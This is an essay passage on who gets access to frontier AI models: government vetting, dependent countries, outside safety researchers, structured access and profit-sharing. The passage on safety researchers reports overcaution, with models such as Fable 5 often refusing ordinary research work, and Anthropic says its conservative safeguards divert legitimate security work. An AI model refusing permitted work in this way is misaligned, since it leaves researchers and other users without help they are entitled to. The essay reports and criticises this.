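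In July, government officials seemed to be taking over decisions about who could use frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government had begun to decide which companies could use the latest models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, and an official denied that it approved private companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America, though outsiders struggled to understand how the programme worked.

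The reports of a general system rest on anonymous sources, but OpenAI itself had announced the government's vetting of the first 20 or so customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien quotes the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who objected that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Her objection applies to the companies as well. A hospital that Anthropic or an official turns away has no published standard to point to and nobody to appeal to. Officials answer to voters, at least in principle, but they can also punish a critic or reward a donor in ways that a software company can't. Even the Stimson Center, which argues against restriction, concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind. The center worries that less scrupulous companies will follow the precedent.

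### Countries that depend on permission

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that people outside the United States should expect to lose access to the best AI for several reasons, including fear of misuse. Developers also want to stop distillation, because they can't recover the cost of a model if a rival copies its abilities within six months. Leicht expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and conditions that depend on the customer's location.

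Computing power is the other constraint. A company that sells a word processor wants every customer it can get, because another copy costs it almost nothing, but an AI company has to run expensive chips for every answer. When chips are short, serving one customer means turning away another. Leicht accepts that better algorithms will soon make today's abilities cheap, but they won't make the newest model cheap, and he thinks firms and defenders who face strong competition need the newest. The US government might then give American buyers priority access to American AI, as some politicians had proposed for chips, or use access as leverage in a trade dispute.

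If Leicht is right, opening access at the end of the acute risk period would achieve less than its advocates hope, because poorer users still couldn't afford to run the AI. For the same reason, the restriction wouldn't cause all the inequality that exists while it lasts. A series of temporary delays might also put the people who have to wait at a permanent disadvantage, because by the time everyone could use one model freely, its successor would be restricted.

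Britain soon felt this dependence. In September 2026 its AI Security Institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Trump administration had reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had judged them secure. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test the latest models before release. Asked whether this would last, he said that anyone reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about whether access would be permanent. Britain had much to lose, as two government pilots had used leading AI to find what NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports were more than 1,000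 potential weaknesses.

A country that loses American AI can turn to Chinese models, but the same pressures are slowing their development. Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model. A US rule of 19 November also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. One person who knew Moonshot's operations said that if it lost that computing power entirely, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of the usual six months. Such delays lengthen the catch-up lag, as advocates of waiting want, but they also make downloadable Chinese models a less reliable fallback for governments that had counted on them.

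### Safety researchers left behind

Much AI safety work happens outside the companies that build AI. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, argues that the outside researchers may fall far behind. Companies might never release their best models, or release them months late. They might add safeguards that their own staff don't face, charge more than a small charity can pay, or refuse to let outsiders train the model for a particular task.

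The same lag does more damage as progress speeds up. The post uses figures from a model by the AI Futures Project to compare the company's staff with outsiders who are six months behind. In June 2028, AI would make software research 2.8 times as fast for the staff and perhaps 1.5 times as fast for the outsiders. By February 2029 the figures would be 84 and 3.3, so the staff's speedup would be about 25 times the outsiders'. This is a forecast based on another forecast, and according to the post it probably overstates the gap, because outsiders do less programming. Still, the gap does seem likely to grow, and this matters for the argument for delay because a restriction that slows down people working on alignment can prolong the acute risk period.

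The post's author didn't think safeguards were a serious obstacle yet, but several people who replied had found that they were. One said that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI, even with Claude Opus 4.8. Another, who works on strategy at the research group Forethought, said that Fable 5 often refused to help during about five days of use, though the work was mostly reviewing documents and thinking through ideas.

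Researchers who need a company's goodwill may also be slow to criticise it. In the replies, people disputed whether METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, should say publicly what access it has. One person defended silence because a company that makes an exception for one group will get requests from all the others. Another found it absurd for safety researchers to make the companies' arguments for them. The second person seems right, at least about a model already on sale, since the public can't judge a safety test without knowing which version the testers used.

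### Arrangements between closed and open

Several arrangements could reduce these costs without giving everyone the full system. They can be combined, and developers already combine some of them.

| Arrangement | Cost it reduces | Cost it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Lost income and many lost uses | Dependence on the provider |
| Early access for defenders | Damage from attacks when the ability spreads | Favouritism in choosing the defenders |
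| Wide use of safeguarded models | Lost income for most people | Delays in medicine and security, where safeguards are strictest |
| Access for researchers and overseers | Slower safety research and weak supervision | Nearly everything the public loses |
| Shared profits | Lost income | Dependence, and no say in decisions |
| Public authority over release | Arbitrary choices by companies or officials | No voice for people in other countries |

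*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the idea behind most hosted AI services. The developer keeps the system and lets people use it at arm's length, as a tool, rather than publishing it as information. The developer has to limit what users can do and stop them from altering or copying the system to get round those limits. Shevlane thought this worked best when the AI ran on the developer's own servers. Users gain most of the practical value, but the developer can still change the rules or cut off access, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026.

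Giving defenders early access is difficult because someone has to decide who counts as a defender. An American company may think first of the firms that run American infrastructure, while a citizen of a small country might name that country's own security agency. Putting a government in charge also creates a conflict of interest. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency with a private stock of software flaws would want to know which of those flaws a new model can find, so that it could use them before anyone fixed them. The body that chooses the defenders shouldn't be one that benefits when they are slow to fix flaws.

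Safeguarded models do the most to restore ordinary uses. But Anthropic told Axios that it had set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch, so they would also divert some legitimate security work. They also cover biology and chemistry, which medical researchers need, and this is a problem for the argument about lives. An accountant can get nearly everything from a safeguarded model while a cancer laboratory still has to wait. Anthropic has planned separate approval for biologists, which would help but again raises the question of who selects them.

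Outside researchers need two kinds of access. To *use* AI for their own work, they need the best model, with few refusals and enough computing time. To *study* AI, they may need to retrain it or look at its internal workings, which is more likely to reveal trade secrets. A reply to *Model access for third-parties* argues that both matter about equally. It adds that giving such access to far fewer outsiders than employees needn't raise the risk much, and that companies will want systems that stay safe even when they can't fully trust their own staff. Overseers such as courts and legislatures also need access, to keep up with the group they supervise. These arrangements give the public nothing directly, but they may shorten the wait for broad access.

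If a public authority controlled release, rules would replace private lists. A legislature could publish the conditions for approval, require reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal. This is quite different from what the White House reportedly did in July, although both involve government decisions. Bostrom warns that sensible conditions are hard to state precisely, and that a restriction with a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where fewer people can watch it. A law that bound civilian users but not the army would leave the public without a say over the more dangerous part of the problem.

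### Benefits without access

If a controlling group shared everything its AI produced, people might not mind being unable to use the AI. For some products this seems right. A vaccine protects a child equally well whether or not the parents could have designed it. Seger and colleagues note that money could be shared too, if governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone a basic income.

Other benefits come only from using the system. Seger and colleagues mention people with little education who use ChatGPT to write a formal complaint. Nobody can write those complaints for them in advance, and a group in control of the AI might not want some of them written. The group also has to guess what people want. It would probably think of a cure for cancer, but would be less likely to think of a tool for one village's irrigation dispute.

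Income without access also leaves people in a weak bargaining position. Suppose a worker and a firm can earn 100 together and split the gain from cooperating equally. A worker who could earn 40 alone with an AI gets that 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70 in total. A worker who could earn nothing alone gets 50. If the firm's AI can later do the whole job, the first worker still has 40, while the second has nothing to offer and gets nothing. A public payment of 60 would make the second worker richer than the first, but whoever pays it could cut it to 10, and the worker could only ask them not to.

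A government that depends on payments from a foreign AI company has the same problem on a larger scale. It has no AI industry of its own to tax, and it can't threaten to switch suppliers because there is no rival.

But access protects people less than this example suggests. The provider of a hosted service can withdraw it, and then the first worker loses the 40 too. Even a worker who owns a copy of the model needs computing power to run it, and will earn less if millions of others offer the same service. A subscription to someone else's AI may give people a better income without giving them much more power than a monthly payment would.

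People can also have bargaining power without access. They can own shares in the company, vote for the government that regulates it, or control something it needs. Leicht suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of the latest AI. If a company broke the contract, it would be left with an expensive data centre and no electricity to run it. If the US government ordered the company to break the contract, its investors would have a reason to object. Their objection might well fail, since Anthropic withdrew two models within days of an order, but the host country could still withhold the electricity. A similar contract could guarantee medicines or a share of profits to a country with no access to the AI.

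Under the Windfall Clause, with its example threshold of 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until it made over $1 trillion a year in profit. It could become the most powerful organisation in the world before making its first payment. A lower threshold would help. So would paying part of the benefit in voting shares, which would give the people waiting for access some influence over how long they waited.
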